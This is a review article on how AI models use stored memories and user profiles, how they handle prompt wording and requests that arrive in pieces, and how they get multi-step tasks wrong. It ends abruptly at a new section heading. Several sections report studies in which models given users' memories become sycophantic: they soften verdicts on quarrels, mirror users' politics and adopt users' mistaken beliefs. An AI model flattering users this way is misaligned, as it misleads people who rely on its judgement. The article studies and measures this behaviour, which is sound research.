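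An assistant also shouldn't assume that every life event changes what a person wants. To make their simulation realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six related preferences on a seven-point scale before and after events they had planned. Only 17.5% of the events were followed by large shifts, in which two to five ratings moved by at least three points.

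### Wrong guesses about the user

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 saved memories from ChatGPT users who donated their data. It covers the older system, which stored memories as individual notes. When one user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". That is a reasonable guess, but the user could have been choosing music for a friend's party.

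Dash and colleagues report that 84% of memories were directly grounded in what users had said. That figure comes from counting how many of a memory's words also appeared in the user's history, including earlier memories, so it doesn't show that the memory was true. A better check used GPT-4o to judge whether each memory followed from the conversation:

- The user had said it directly or in other words: 77%
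- It was a logical inference: 14%
- It had weak support: 5%
- It had no support: 4%

The 65 users with memories had about 32 each, so the last two groups amount to roughly three doubtful memories per person. Some of these may have been correct, because GPT-4o didn't have access to files users had uploaded. Even an accurate memory can be useless later, such as one recording that the user had "reverted the Senate's ability to dissolve the House in their model".

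### Whether people prefer personalised replies

Giving an assistant more information about a user doesn't reliably produce replies the user likes better. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 people compare pairs of replies to requests from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5) wrote both replies in a pair, one with notes about the person and one without. The researchers also varied how strongly they told the model to use the notes.

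| Instruction to the model | Preferred reply with memory | Preferred reply without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memory only if it meaningfully improves the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memory where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memory whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

People disliked heavy use of their personal details, and even when the details were used carefully, they only slightly preferred replies with memory. Results also depended on the model. With the middle instruction, people tended to prefer GPT-5.2's and Claude Opus 5's replies with memory, but they chose Gemini's reply without memory almost twice as often as the one with it.

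The study doesn't show how often memory helps in ordinary use. From each person's 100 recent requests, an AI judge picked the 15 where memory made the biggest difference to the reply. That probably left out many requests where replies with and without memory would have been similar. The researchers also supplied nine notes per request through their own search system instead of using each product's memory feature. When ten participants repeated their comparisons three days later, they favoured the same reply only 68% of the time.

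Automated judges favoured replies with memory much more than people did. Where people had a strong preference, they chose the reply with memory 45% of the time, while GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time and a preference model 81%. A company that used such judges in training could therefore teach its assistant to mention personal facts more often than users want. OpenAI's recall test rewards replies that use the right facts correctly, so its score can also rise without users liking the replies any better. Memory can also make an assistant more agreeable.

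### Surprise, privacy and control

Many people don't know what an assistant has stored. In *Biased or Personalized?*, a July 2026 study of AI-assisted programming, 15 of 20 participants knew that information could carry over between ChatGPT chats, but only 12 knew about features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. Participants generally preferred an assistant that remembered details within a project to one that carried personal facts into unrelated chats. A programmer benefits when the assistant remembers how a piece of software works, but may not want it to mention personal matters such as a divorce.

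Users rarely decide what ChatGPT saves. Dash and colleagues found that only 4% of memories came from an explicit request, such as "remember" or "note that". Their search for such words may have missed requests phrased differently, but probably not enough to change the overall picture. For *AI Never Forgets* (2026), Chen, Molina and colleagues interviewed 20 ChatGPT users about memory and privacy. Xu and colleagues reviewed this and similar studies, and report that what a system has kept often surprises people, and that inaccurate or misplaced memories make them uncomfortable.

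Estimates of how much of this information is sensitive vary widely. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found sensitive health disclosures in 41% of ChatGPT memory entries. Dash and colleagues' figures imply that about 4% of memories contained health information, although 35% of participants had at least one such memory. The two studies probably differ in whom they sampled and what they counted as a health disclosure, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate for all users.

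Xu and colleagues asked 146 people about times when they had wanted an AI to forget something, and collected 179 incidents. Some hadn't realised that the assistant was storing anything. Others couldn't find the right memory in a long list, or deleted it and still doubted that it was "truly gone". The researchers recruited only people who had wanted something forgotten, so the incidents don't show how common these problems are.

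Many of these people had good reasons to share the information, such as to get advice about a relationship or a legal problem. Private modes help only if the user thinks to use them before starting the chat. Xu and colleagues therefore built a prototype that lets users choose categories in advance, such as health or family, and keeps conversations about those topics out of memory. Fifteen people tried it in sessions of about an hour and said it was easier to understand and more trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards.

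## How knowing the user can make an assistant more agreeable

The facts that help an assistant tailor a reply to a user can also indicate what that user would like to hear. An assistant with a note that someone takes pride in their cooking may give them a better recipe, but it may also judge them more leniently when they describe a quarrel with a dinner guest. Several studies from 2026 tested for this effect and most found it, although its size depends heavily on the model and on how the information reaches the model.

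### Adapting the explanation or the verdict

*MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant with a stored note that the user is a cardiologist. If the user asks about a new treatment guideline, the assistant can use technical terms and skip the basics. Suppose the user then asks which of two treatments a patient should have and mentions preferring A, but the patient's results support B. The note can still affect how the assistant explains its answer, but it should recommend B, as it would to a medical student. If it recommends A because the user is a cardiologist, it has changed its answer to suit the user.

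Some personal facts should change an assistant's answer. If the patient is allergic to treatment B, the assistant may well have to change its recommendation, because the allergy affects which treatment is safer. But it shouldn't tell users they are fit just because they take pride in being fit.

### Advice with and without a student's history

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence from real users. For two weeks, 38 students at 11 US colleges asked the study's chatbot their usual questions. It ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept everything in one continuous conversation. The students sent an average of 90 queries each, on subjects such as data analysis, budgeting and stress.

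The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten quarrels, with and without a student's history in the context. They adapted the quarrels from r/AmITheAsshole posts in which readers had blamed the poster. In one, a cancelled flight strands two friends in France for 17 hours, and the one with a visa leaves the other at the airport and goes to a hotel. Each request ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The researchers used GPT-4o to check the replies for agreement sycophancy, which Jain and colleagues define as overly agreeable or flattering replies that reflect a user's positive self-image. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done something wrong.

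The models answered without any context and with three kinds of context:

- unrelated ChatGPT-generated conversations about facts and writing tasks, as long as the student's own history
- the student's full conversation with the study chatbot
- a memory profile, which was a summary of the student's personality in up to 20 sentences

The table gives each model's rate of agreement sycophancy without context, then the change in percentage points with each kind of context. "n.s." marks changes that were not statistically significant.

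| Model | No context | Unrelated text | Full conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −1 (n.s.) | +2 (n.s.) | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −9 | +5 (n.s.) | +3 (n.s.) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | −6 (n.s.) |

The changes the paper reports as percentages are percentage points, so Gemini's "45%" means a rise from 30% to about 75%, two and a half times the original rate. The 45 points strictly apply only to the eight students who were neither men nor liberals, because the analysis let the effect vary with gender and politics. The average across all groups, weighted by size, is about 42 points.

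GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either the conversation or the memory profile. However, an alternative analysis in the paper's appendix, which combines all the conditions, found a significant 6-point rise with memory profiles, so a small effect on GPT 5.1 is quite possible.

Text unrelated to the student raised agreement in three models. For Gemini and GPT 4.1 Mini, it had nearly as much effect as the student's own conversation, so much of the increase from the conversation may have nothing to do with knowing the user. Length can't explain the larger effect of the memory profiles, which were far shorter than the conversations. But the prompt that supplied each profile also included an instruction to use the student's personality traits in the reply. Jain and colleagues suggest that instructions to personalise may matter more than the user's history. They couldn't test the memory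 features of the consumer apps.

GPT-4o matched the majority view of three human annotators on 81.5% of 300 replies, while the annotators agreed with one another 75.2% of the time on average. This level of agreement is reasonable for such judgements, but the check didn't include any replies written with memory profiles, where the largest increases appeared. The Reddit verdicts are also uncertain, because they applied to the original posts, which the researchers had shortened considerably. The baseline rates are therefore not error rates. The increases are more informative, because only the information about the user changed.

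The study had 38 students, enough to detect large average effects but too few to show reliably whether some kinds of user get more agreement than others. All the students' histories came from conversations with one model, and the ten quarrels left out romance, marriage and children. The effect could be larger or smaller for a parent who has confided in an assistant for a year.

### Mirroring a user's politics

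Jain and colleagues also measured perspective sycophancy, in which a model excessively reflects the user's viewpoint, perhaps without endorsing anything the user has said. For example, a model asked about election integrity might propose voter identification to one person and paper ballots to another.

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each suggested government policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's conversation in the context. The students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each reply matched their own political views. They gave the two versions different ratings about half the time, but including the conversation did not significantly raise the average rating.

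The researchers then asked both models to guess each student's politics and had the students rate the guesses. Replies matched a student's views more closely when the model's guess was more accurate. The match was about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.25 points higher for GPT 4.1 Mini when the guess was "very accurate" than when the model had no idea of the student's politics. This makes sense, because a model can't mirror views it hasn't worked out. But the researchers didn't randomly assign accurate guesses, and students who reveal their politics while asking about other things may differ from those who don't.

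GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students, and Claude's for 45%. Claude more often declined to guess. After one student's conversations about statistics and laboratory results, Claude said it had no basis for a guess, while GPT 4.1 Mini inferred that the student was a pragmatic centrist.

### Larger tests with invented users

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how user profiles affect 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 3,298 messages to suit invented users, and each message contained a claim that might invite undeserved agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the matching user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

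A profile of a different person had little effect, and a long run of maths, science and coding questions lowered agreement by 1.5 points. That drop conflicts with the increases Jain and colleagues found with unrelated text. The two studies used different models and measures, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted agreement only where the user's claim didn't deserve it. Their smaller average is probably a better guide to the effect of a plain profile, though tests with invented users and deliberately tempting messages can't show how often assistants agree undeservedly in ordinary chats.

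*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) measured sympathy and verdicts separately. Nine models answered questions with and without a randomly chosen description of the user's background and personality, and GPT-4o Mini compared the two replies. The table lists how often the personalised reply showed more of each feature, so 50% means no difference.

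| Feature of the reply | Quarrels from Reddit | Other personal advice |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings | 64% | 66% |
| Hedges or defers | 68% | 70% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 51% | 27% |
| Differs in how it assigns blame | 50% | not measured |

In quarrels, personalised replies were softer than generic ones but did not shift the blame. In other advice, they challenged the user's framing more often, possibly because the generic version contained only a question, while the description in the personalised version gave the model grounds to question the user's account.

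Differences in the prompts may explain the apparent conflict with Jain and colleagues' findings on Reddit quarrels. Kelley and Riedl did not tell the models how to use the description, whereas the earlier memory prompt included an instruction to use the student's traits. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, companies could reduce the effect by changing how they introduce memories to the model.

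In debates, however, when a user strongly disagreed with a position the model had just defended, the personalised reply was more open to the user's view in 73% of comparisons. In ten-round arguments with one Qwen model, a description of the user did not by itself make the model abandon its position significantly more often, but arguments based on the user's supposed personal experience did. Some of those changes of position could be reasonable, since personal experience can be relevant evidence.

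### Memories that leave out the correction

A memory system can also make an assistant more agreeable by storing only one side of a conversation. If a user expresses a mistaken belief and the assistant corrects it, the system may save the belief without the correction. Later, the model treats the belief as a fact about the user and may adapt its answer to fit that belief.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested this with three commercial services for adding memory to chatbots. They generated conversations in which a user held a misconception, then asked the model a related question. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without the history switched to the user's wrong answer. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2.

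| What the model could read | Moral questions | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Full chat history | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |
| Memories from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Memories from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |

Mem0 supplied an average of only 1.3 short notes per moral conversation, yet these notes had far more influence than the full exchange. With Mem0, the rate of switching hardly changed when the simulated assistant criticised the user's belief instead of supporting it, but it fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the user also accepted the correction. An explicit "I was wrong about that" from the user may therefore protect later answers better than the assistant's objection, at least with this kind of memory.

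Remembering a user's beliefs can also improve answers. When the stored belief was right, the memory led models that had first answered wrongly to the correct answer in 72% to 87% of moral cases. The models tended to follow the memory whether it was right or wrong.

This may help explain why studies disagree about factual questions. Kelley and Riedl found that general descriptions of users did not systematically increase factual sycophancy. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added memories that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a user recalling from school that the Great Wall is visible from space. Accuracy fell in all three models they tested, with the largest drop in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 56.1% to 40.2%. A specific mistaken belief seems to harm factual accuracy more than a general profile does.

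### Irrelevant memories

Models also bring personal facts into answers where they don't belong. *PersistBench* tested 18 models for this problem and for sycophancy caused by remembered facts about the user. The median model failed 53% of the tests for irrelevant use and about 97% of those for sycophancy. A particularly common fault was letting facts about a user's education influence answers about health.

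These figures greatly exaggerate the risk in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a combination as a failure if any of three replies was bad. For GPT-5.2, the sycophancy rate was 59% under that rule but 36% for a single reply. Memory still mattered, because switching it off in five models lowered their average sycophancy rate to about 30%.

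Other benchmarks cover further kinds of overuse. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests whether an assistant keeps returning to the same preference or mentions private information in the wrong setting. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes questions about things the user never said, to see whether the model will confirm a false memory.

### Keeping useful memories without the agreement

The simplest remedy is to give the model fewer memories, but this also removes useful ones. In *PersistBench*, a strict filter that kept only memories worded similarly to the question cut the average sycophancy failure rate from 88% to 14%, but raised the rate of failure to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%. Having a second model choose the relevant memories did less damage to personalisation but left sycophancy almost unchanged.

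The researchers used software to refine a prompt based on the models' mistakes. The resulting prompt told models to separate relevant from irrelevant memories and never to treat a user's beliefs as fact. This more selective prompt achieved a better balance than an instruction to ignore memories by default, allowing more useful personalisation.

Bensal and colleagues instead changed what the system stores, replacing Mem0's notes with summaries of similar length that included the assistant's side of the conversation. Sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and accuracy on a separate memory test rose slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%. A warning that memories might contain misconceptions reduced sycophancy only to 26.5% and slightly lowered recall. The summaries are promising, but they could become less reliable over months of use because the researchers had no way to update them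 when later conversations contradicted earlier ones.

True memories can mislead an assistant too, so better storage won't solve the whole problem. Ning and colleagues selected questions with accurate, relevant memories and found that adding the memories lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%. Every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the memory. Their proposed system therefore limits what each memory may influence. For the cardiologist, it could let the note affect the vocabulary but not the choice of treatment, then check the draft answer against that limit. They report better use of memory across three benchmarks, but haven't tested whether people prefer the resulting replies.

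Jain and colleagues suggest another approach, in which a system compares its personalised reply with one written without context and checks whether the verdict changes. Users can make a rough comparison themselves by asking the same question in a chat without memory, such as Claude's incognito mode, although a single difference could be due to chance.

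## Why wording and missing details change the answer

An assistant that knows nothing about a user has only the prompt to go on, and small differences in the prompt can change its answer. Suppose someone asks "What can I take for a headache?" and the assistant recommends ibuprofen. The answer might have been different for any of three reasons, which people often lump together as prompt sensitivity:

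- The person could have typed "Which painkiller is good for headaches?", which asks for the same thing, and got paracetamol.
- They could have sent the original question again and got paracetamol by chance.
- They could have mentioned that they take a blood thinner, which makes ibuprofen risky.

Strictly speaking, prompt sensitivity refers only to changes in the answer between equivalent wordings. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) uses a separate term, specification fragility, for failures caused by an incomplete or ambiguous request. The distinction matters because rewording a question doesn't supply a missing detail such as the blood thinner. "Ibuprofen is best, isn't it?" isn't equivalent to a neutral question, because it reveals an opinion that the assistant may echo.

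### How researchers measure sensitivity

To measure the effect of wording, researchers write several versions of the same request, check that they mean the same thing, and score the model on each. They then report the average score and the spread, the gap between the best and worst scores. In this invented example, each score is the percentage of 100 questions that a model answers correctly.

| | Scores | Average | Spread |
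|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, five wordings | 82, 78, 80, 81, 79 | 80 | 4 |
| Model B, five wordings | 94, 90, 86, 78, 52 | 80 | 42 |
| Model B, first wording five times | 94, 92, 95, 93, 91 | 93 | 4 |

The two models have the same average, but someone who happens to choose the fifth wording gets a wrong answer from model B about half the time. The last row shows how much scores vary by chance when the wording stays the same. For model B this is only 4 points, so most of its 42-point spread must come from the wording. Model A's 4-point spread could be due to chance alone.

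Accuracy can also stay the same while the answers change. A model could get 80 out of 100 questions right with each of two wordings and still answer as many as 40 of them differently. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes two measures by Errica and colleagues that detect such changes. One of them, sensitivity, tracks how much a model's answers change across rewordings, whether or not they are right. This makes it useful for personal advice, which usually has no answer key.

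Researchers study the effect of missing details by comparing the model's answers to complete and incomplete requests, or by counting how often it responds with a question about the missing information.

### Early findings on wording

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing, capital letters and the symbols between parts. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, varied by up to 76 percentage points. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were also sensitive to formatting. A format that worked well for one model often did not work well for another, so comparing models on a single prompt format could produce the wrong ranking.

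Differences in phrasing also had large effects in two studies cited in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), though all the models tested are now obsolete. In one, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% with its worst prompt and about 55% with its best. In the other, which tested 20 models on 39 tasks, paraphrasing the instructions changed which models performed best.

People without technical training had trouble finding prompts that worked. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) gave non-experts a tool for designing a chatbot through written instructions. Participants tried prompts as they occurred to them instead of testing them systematically. They drew broad conclusions from one or two results and expected the model to respond to instructions as a person would.

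In *Choosing Between an LLM versus Search for Learning*, Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 business-school students who had just used ChatGPT and Google to study unfamiliar topics. The researchers had favoured applicants who rated their own AI skills highly, yet some were still unsure how to word their questions. One wondered "are there more meanings to what I'm asking?" Another had tried ten different prompts without getting the answer. Students found Google more forgiving, because a vague search still returned something useful. A search engine also shows many results, so users can see several interpretations of a vague query, whereas an assistant usually picks one.

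### How much wording matters now

Current models are still sensitive to wording, but how sensitive depends on the kind of change. *Brittlebench* (March 2026) altered individual words, padded prompts with extra text and paraphrased them, and all the models lost accuracy. The leading commercial models scored higher overall than models anyone can download, but their scores fell by about as many points.

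In October, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no such effect with more careful rewording. It asked models which of two things they would deal with first, such as an unframed watercolour getting wet in the rain or a healthy spaniel in a waterproof coat. Across 262 paraphrased questions, none of the four models reliably changed how often it put the living creature first. The researchers discarded every paraphrase that either of two judges rejected, so the models never saw clumsy or ambiguous rewordings. They also measured the models' overall tendency to put the living creature first rather than their accuracy, and individual answers could have changed in both directions and cancelled out.

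Real users don't check their paraphrases, and a slight change of emphasis can matter in a health question. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) cites research in which the framing of a patient's question changed a model's medical conclusion, even though the model had the same evidence.

### Whether prompting tricks still help

Many popular prompting tricks date from models that needed more guidance. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced the best-known one, which uses worked examples to get a model to write out its intermediate steps. This improved results on many problems, but the gain varied widely with the examples and did not fully carry over from one model to another.

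Newer reasoning models work through intermediate steps without being told to. *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025) repeats OpenAI's advice to give such models plain requests, since step-by-step instructions may make them perform worse. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 and similarly found that detailed rules for how to reason stopped helping once a model was capable enough, and could hinder it. A prompt saved in 2024 may therefore need simplifying.

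Another common trick is to tell the assistant to act as an expert. According to research cited in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, assigning a persona does not reliably improve accuracy and sometimes reduces it.

Specific wording has held up better. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analysed 132,000 prompt variations and found that prompts with higher average scores also gave steadier results when their style changed. The steadier prompts tended to contain terms from the relevant field and explicit instructions. "Compare the side effects of ibuprofen and paracetamol" has both, unlike "tell me about painkillers". This finding is a correlation, and it is of limited help to people who don't know the right terms, who often need advice most.

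### A medical trial with the public

The best evidence on what happens when ordinary people describe a problem themselves comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Adlam describes the design in *LLM chatbots look smart in tests*. The trial involved 1,298 adults in the UK and ten medical scenarios written by doctors. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual sources of information. Participants then said what might be wrong with the person in the scenario and what care that person needed, from self-care at home to an ambulance.

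The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that the models alone identified a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. People with a chatbot did no better on either question than those using their usual sources.

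The models were therefore much better at naming conditions than at judging how urgent they were. Someone deciding whether to go to hospital tonight needs to know the urgency more than the name, and the models would often have misjudged it even with a perfect description of the symptoms.

According to Nature Asia's (2026) summary of the trial, the researchers read 30 of the chats and found that people often gave the model incomplete or incorrect details. The models also sometimes replied with misleading or false information. In other cases, the model mentioned a relevant condition but the participant left it out of their final answer. Thirty chats are enough to show that these problems occur, but not how much each contributed to the gap.

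The comparison favours the models because a doctor had already put the relevant facts into the text they received, while participants had to decide which facts to pass on. Participants were also acting out somebody else's illness from a written description. A real patient can say exactly where it hurts and may be more willing to keep asking, but may also be frightened or forget something.

EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* reports that neither benchmark scores nor the researchers' tests with simulated patients predicted how badly real people would do.

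All three models in the trial are now old. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* includes a test of newer models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The test examined the models' behaviour, such as whether they asked key questions first and corrected unsafe plans, so it can't show whether the public now makes better decisions with them.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

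Giving an assistant details one at a time can make its answer worse, even if the user eventually supplies them all. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting 600 complete instructions into short pieces. One of the instructions is to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The answer is five hours, because he gains 12 an hour. In the split version, the first message is only "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages give the melting rate, the target and the number he can make an hour.

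GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task and ran each conversation ten times. They also gave each model all the pieces at once, as a list, to check whether the rewording alone hurt performance. The table shows the average scores for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test.

| Task | Original request | All pieces in one message | One piece at a time |
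|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands for other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Elementary maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all 15 models, scores fell by an average of 39% when the details arrived one at a time, but by only about 5% when the same pieces came in a single message. For these tasks, the timing of the information mattered far more than its wording.

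Laban and colleagues also separated what a model could do at its best from how much its results varied. For each instruction, they compared the 90th percentile of the ten scores, which is close to the best, with the 10th percentile, which is close to the worst:

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Splitting the request lowered the near-best scores by about 16% but more than doubled unreliability, to around 50 points. The models could often still solve the problem, but whether they did depended heavily on chance.

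The transcripts suggest that this happened because the models tended to attempt a full answer before they had enough information, filling the gaps with assumptions. They then relied too much on their own earlier answers, which stayed in the context, even after the user had supplied the correct details. A random choice in the first reply could therefore affect everything that followed. This also explains why lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, did little for split requests. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 points to 2.8 with complete requests, but stayed at around 30 with split ones.

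The splitting is artificial, since few people would explain a sum in five instalments. But when the researchers divided 31 of the instructions into only two pieces, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still became much less reliable. In other ways, the test was easier than real life, because the simulated user never abandoned the task or changed the request, and eventually gave every detail. The experiment covers only tasks that can be marked right or wrong or scored against a reference, so it provides little evidence about personal advice or creative writing. Translation was unaffected, presumably because a model can translate two new sentences without revising the earlier ones.

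Restating all the details in a last message raised GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but a complete request at the start scored 93.0. Laban and colleagues therefore recommend starting again in a new chat. A user can ask the assistant to list everything they have told it so far, check the list and paste it into the new chat, which won't contain the failed attempts.

### The same problem in newer models

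Laban's team has since repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onwards. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop in accuracy has shrunk from 39% to 33%. Python programming improved most, with some models losing only 10% to 20%. This is slow progress given how much better models have become at single requests.

Other recent tests show similar drops on different tasks. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (July 2026), simulated users changed their requests partway through. Accuracy fell by up to about 30% compared with a single complete request, and GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.5 had more trouble as the changes became more complicated. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (September 2026) found that splitting a question also worsened answers that required combining several facts. Letting the model look things up improved the answers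 overall but did not remove the drop, partly because a fragment of a question makes a poor search query.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on real patients' questions and their follow-ups. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 for opening questions to 59.0 for later ones. The weaker GPT-4o's score fell less, from 58.2 to 50.2. Follow-up questions may be harder, so conversation length may not account for the whole drop.

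One exception is GPT-5's performance in *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests how assistants use evidence from a person's history as the conversation changes. GPT-5 was nearly stable and gave correct, well-grounded answers in all three stages in 76 of 100 cases. That task mainly requires finding the right evidence, whereas the split requests force a model to revise an answer it has already given.

### Who should supply the missing detail

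Users are sometimes to blame for an incomplete prompt. Someone planning a trip, for example, knows their budget and can easily mention it. Users in the 2024 complaint study also had the most success when they spelled out what they wanted.

But people can't volunteer a fact if they don't know it matters. Doctors don't expect patients to give a complete account unprompted, and learn to draw one out by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history agreed with the one finally accepted in 66 cases. If the conversation can reveal that much, an assistant that answers without asking questions is missing its best source of information.

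Models often don't ask for clarification even when they can recognise that a question is unclear. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, of which 575 had more than one reasonable interpretation. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. Most models correctly flagged well over half of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous, but the models almost always answered when simply given the question. Claude models asked for clarification most often, but only for about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

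The models recognised ambiguity less well than this suggests, because many of them also called clear questions ambiguous. They are also old, and the newest include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, *AgentAbstain* (July 2026) summarises other tests with similar results. In one, ten models asked too few questions, and the problem worsened as conversations went on. In another, models using external tools tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them.

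Su and Cardie suspect that preference training discourages models from asking, but they didn't test this.

The interface also matters, because users can miss an assistant's questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) at Google interviewed people as they used successive prototypes of a health assistant that asks for more information, each person using it for their own health problems. In the first round, all ten participants answered questions from a version that asked at least four before giving any advice, and eight preferred it to one that answered immediately. In the second round, the assistant scattered questions through long answers. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions", and only one person in ten replied to them directly.

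This evidence suggests that when the user doesn't know the subject well, the assistant is usually better placed to fix the problem. The user can't be expected to know which detail would change the answer, but a model with the relevant knowledge can ask for it. Designers then need to make the question easy to see.

### When the assistant asks first

Sayres and colleagues then had 130 people try both a later prototype and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash on a health question of their own. The prototype showed its questions in one column and its best answer so far in another. Its first reply included a question in about 96% of conversations, compared with 10% for ordinary Gemini. People who wanted to know the cause of their symptoms also had longer conversations with the prototype, averaging 5.0 turns with it and 3.3 with ordinary Gemini.

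Participants found the prototype more helpful and better tailored to their situation. But when they had to choose an assistant for a future question, they had no clear preference. The layout and the questions changed together, so the study can't separate their effects. It also didn't measure whether the advice was correct.

An experiment from November 2026 suggests that this last omission matters. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a dinner. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three prewritten replies, two of which broke a requirement shown on the screen. In one scenario, a new door lock had to be installed within a week, but the assistant recommended one with a two-week delivery time.

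| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The questions made people more willing to accept any reply, correct or faulty. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and faulty replies hardly changed (22 points without questions and 24 with them), so people were no worse at telling the two apart. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the replies after the questions followed people's stated preferences, while the other group received options chosen at random.

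People who had answered the assistant's questions accepted more faulty replies mainly when the fault was in a part it had asked about. They accepted 60% of those replies, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere, which was not much more than the group that had answered no questions. Someone who has just said they would rather install the lock themselves, and then sees one they can, may feel that the matter is settled and overlook the delivery date. Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether the exchange itself or the tailored reply had this effect.

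Because the replies were prepared in advance, the experiment doesn't show how far questions improve an assistant's answers. But it does allow a rough estimate of how large the improvement would need to be. People accepted 39% of faulty replies without questions and 52% with them, so fewer faulty replies would get through only if:

faulty replies with questions < (39 / 52) × faulty replies without questions

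That means the questions would have to prevent at least a quarter of the faults. If 20 replies in 100 were faulty without questions, people would accept about 8 of them, and an assistant that asked first would have to reduce the 20 to fewer than 15 to do better. The right threshold for real decisions could be quite different, because people in the experiment didn't face the consequences, such as living in the flat or waiting for the lock.

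The faults were also relatively easy to spot. In a pilot study with 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement, but only one noticed that a reply contradicted its own sources. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants run extra checks on the parts of a reply that draw on the user's answers, where people are least likely to catch a mistake.

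## Errors in tasks with several steps

An assistant can have every detail it needs and still make a mistake partway through a task. Planning a family holiday, for example, means choosing dates, finding trains that fit them, adding up the costs and comparing the total with the budget. A mistake about the trains also affects the costs, and the finished plan may be unusable even though most of it is correct.

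### How small error rates add up

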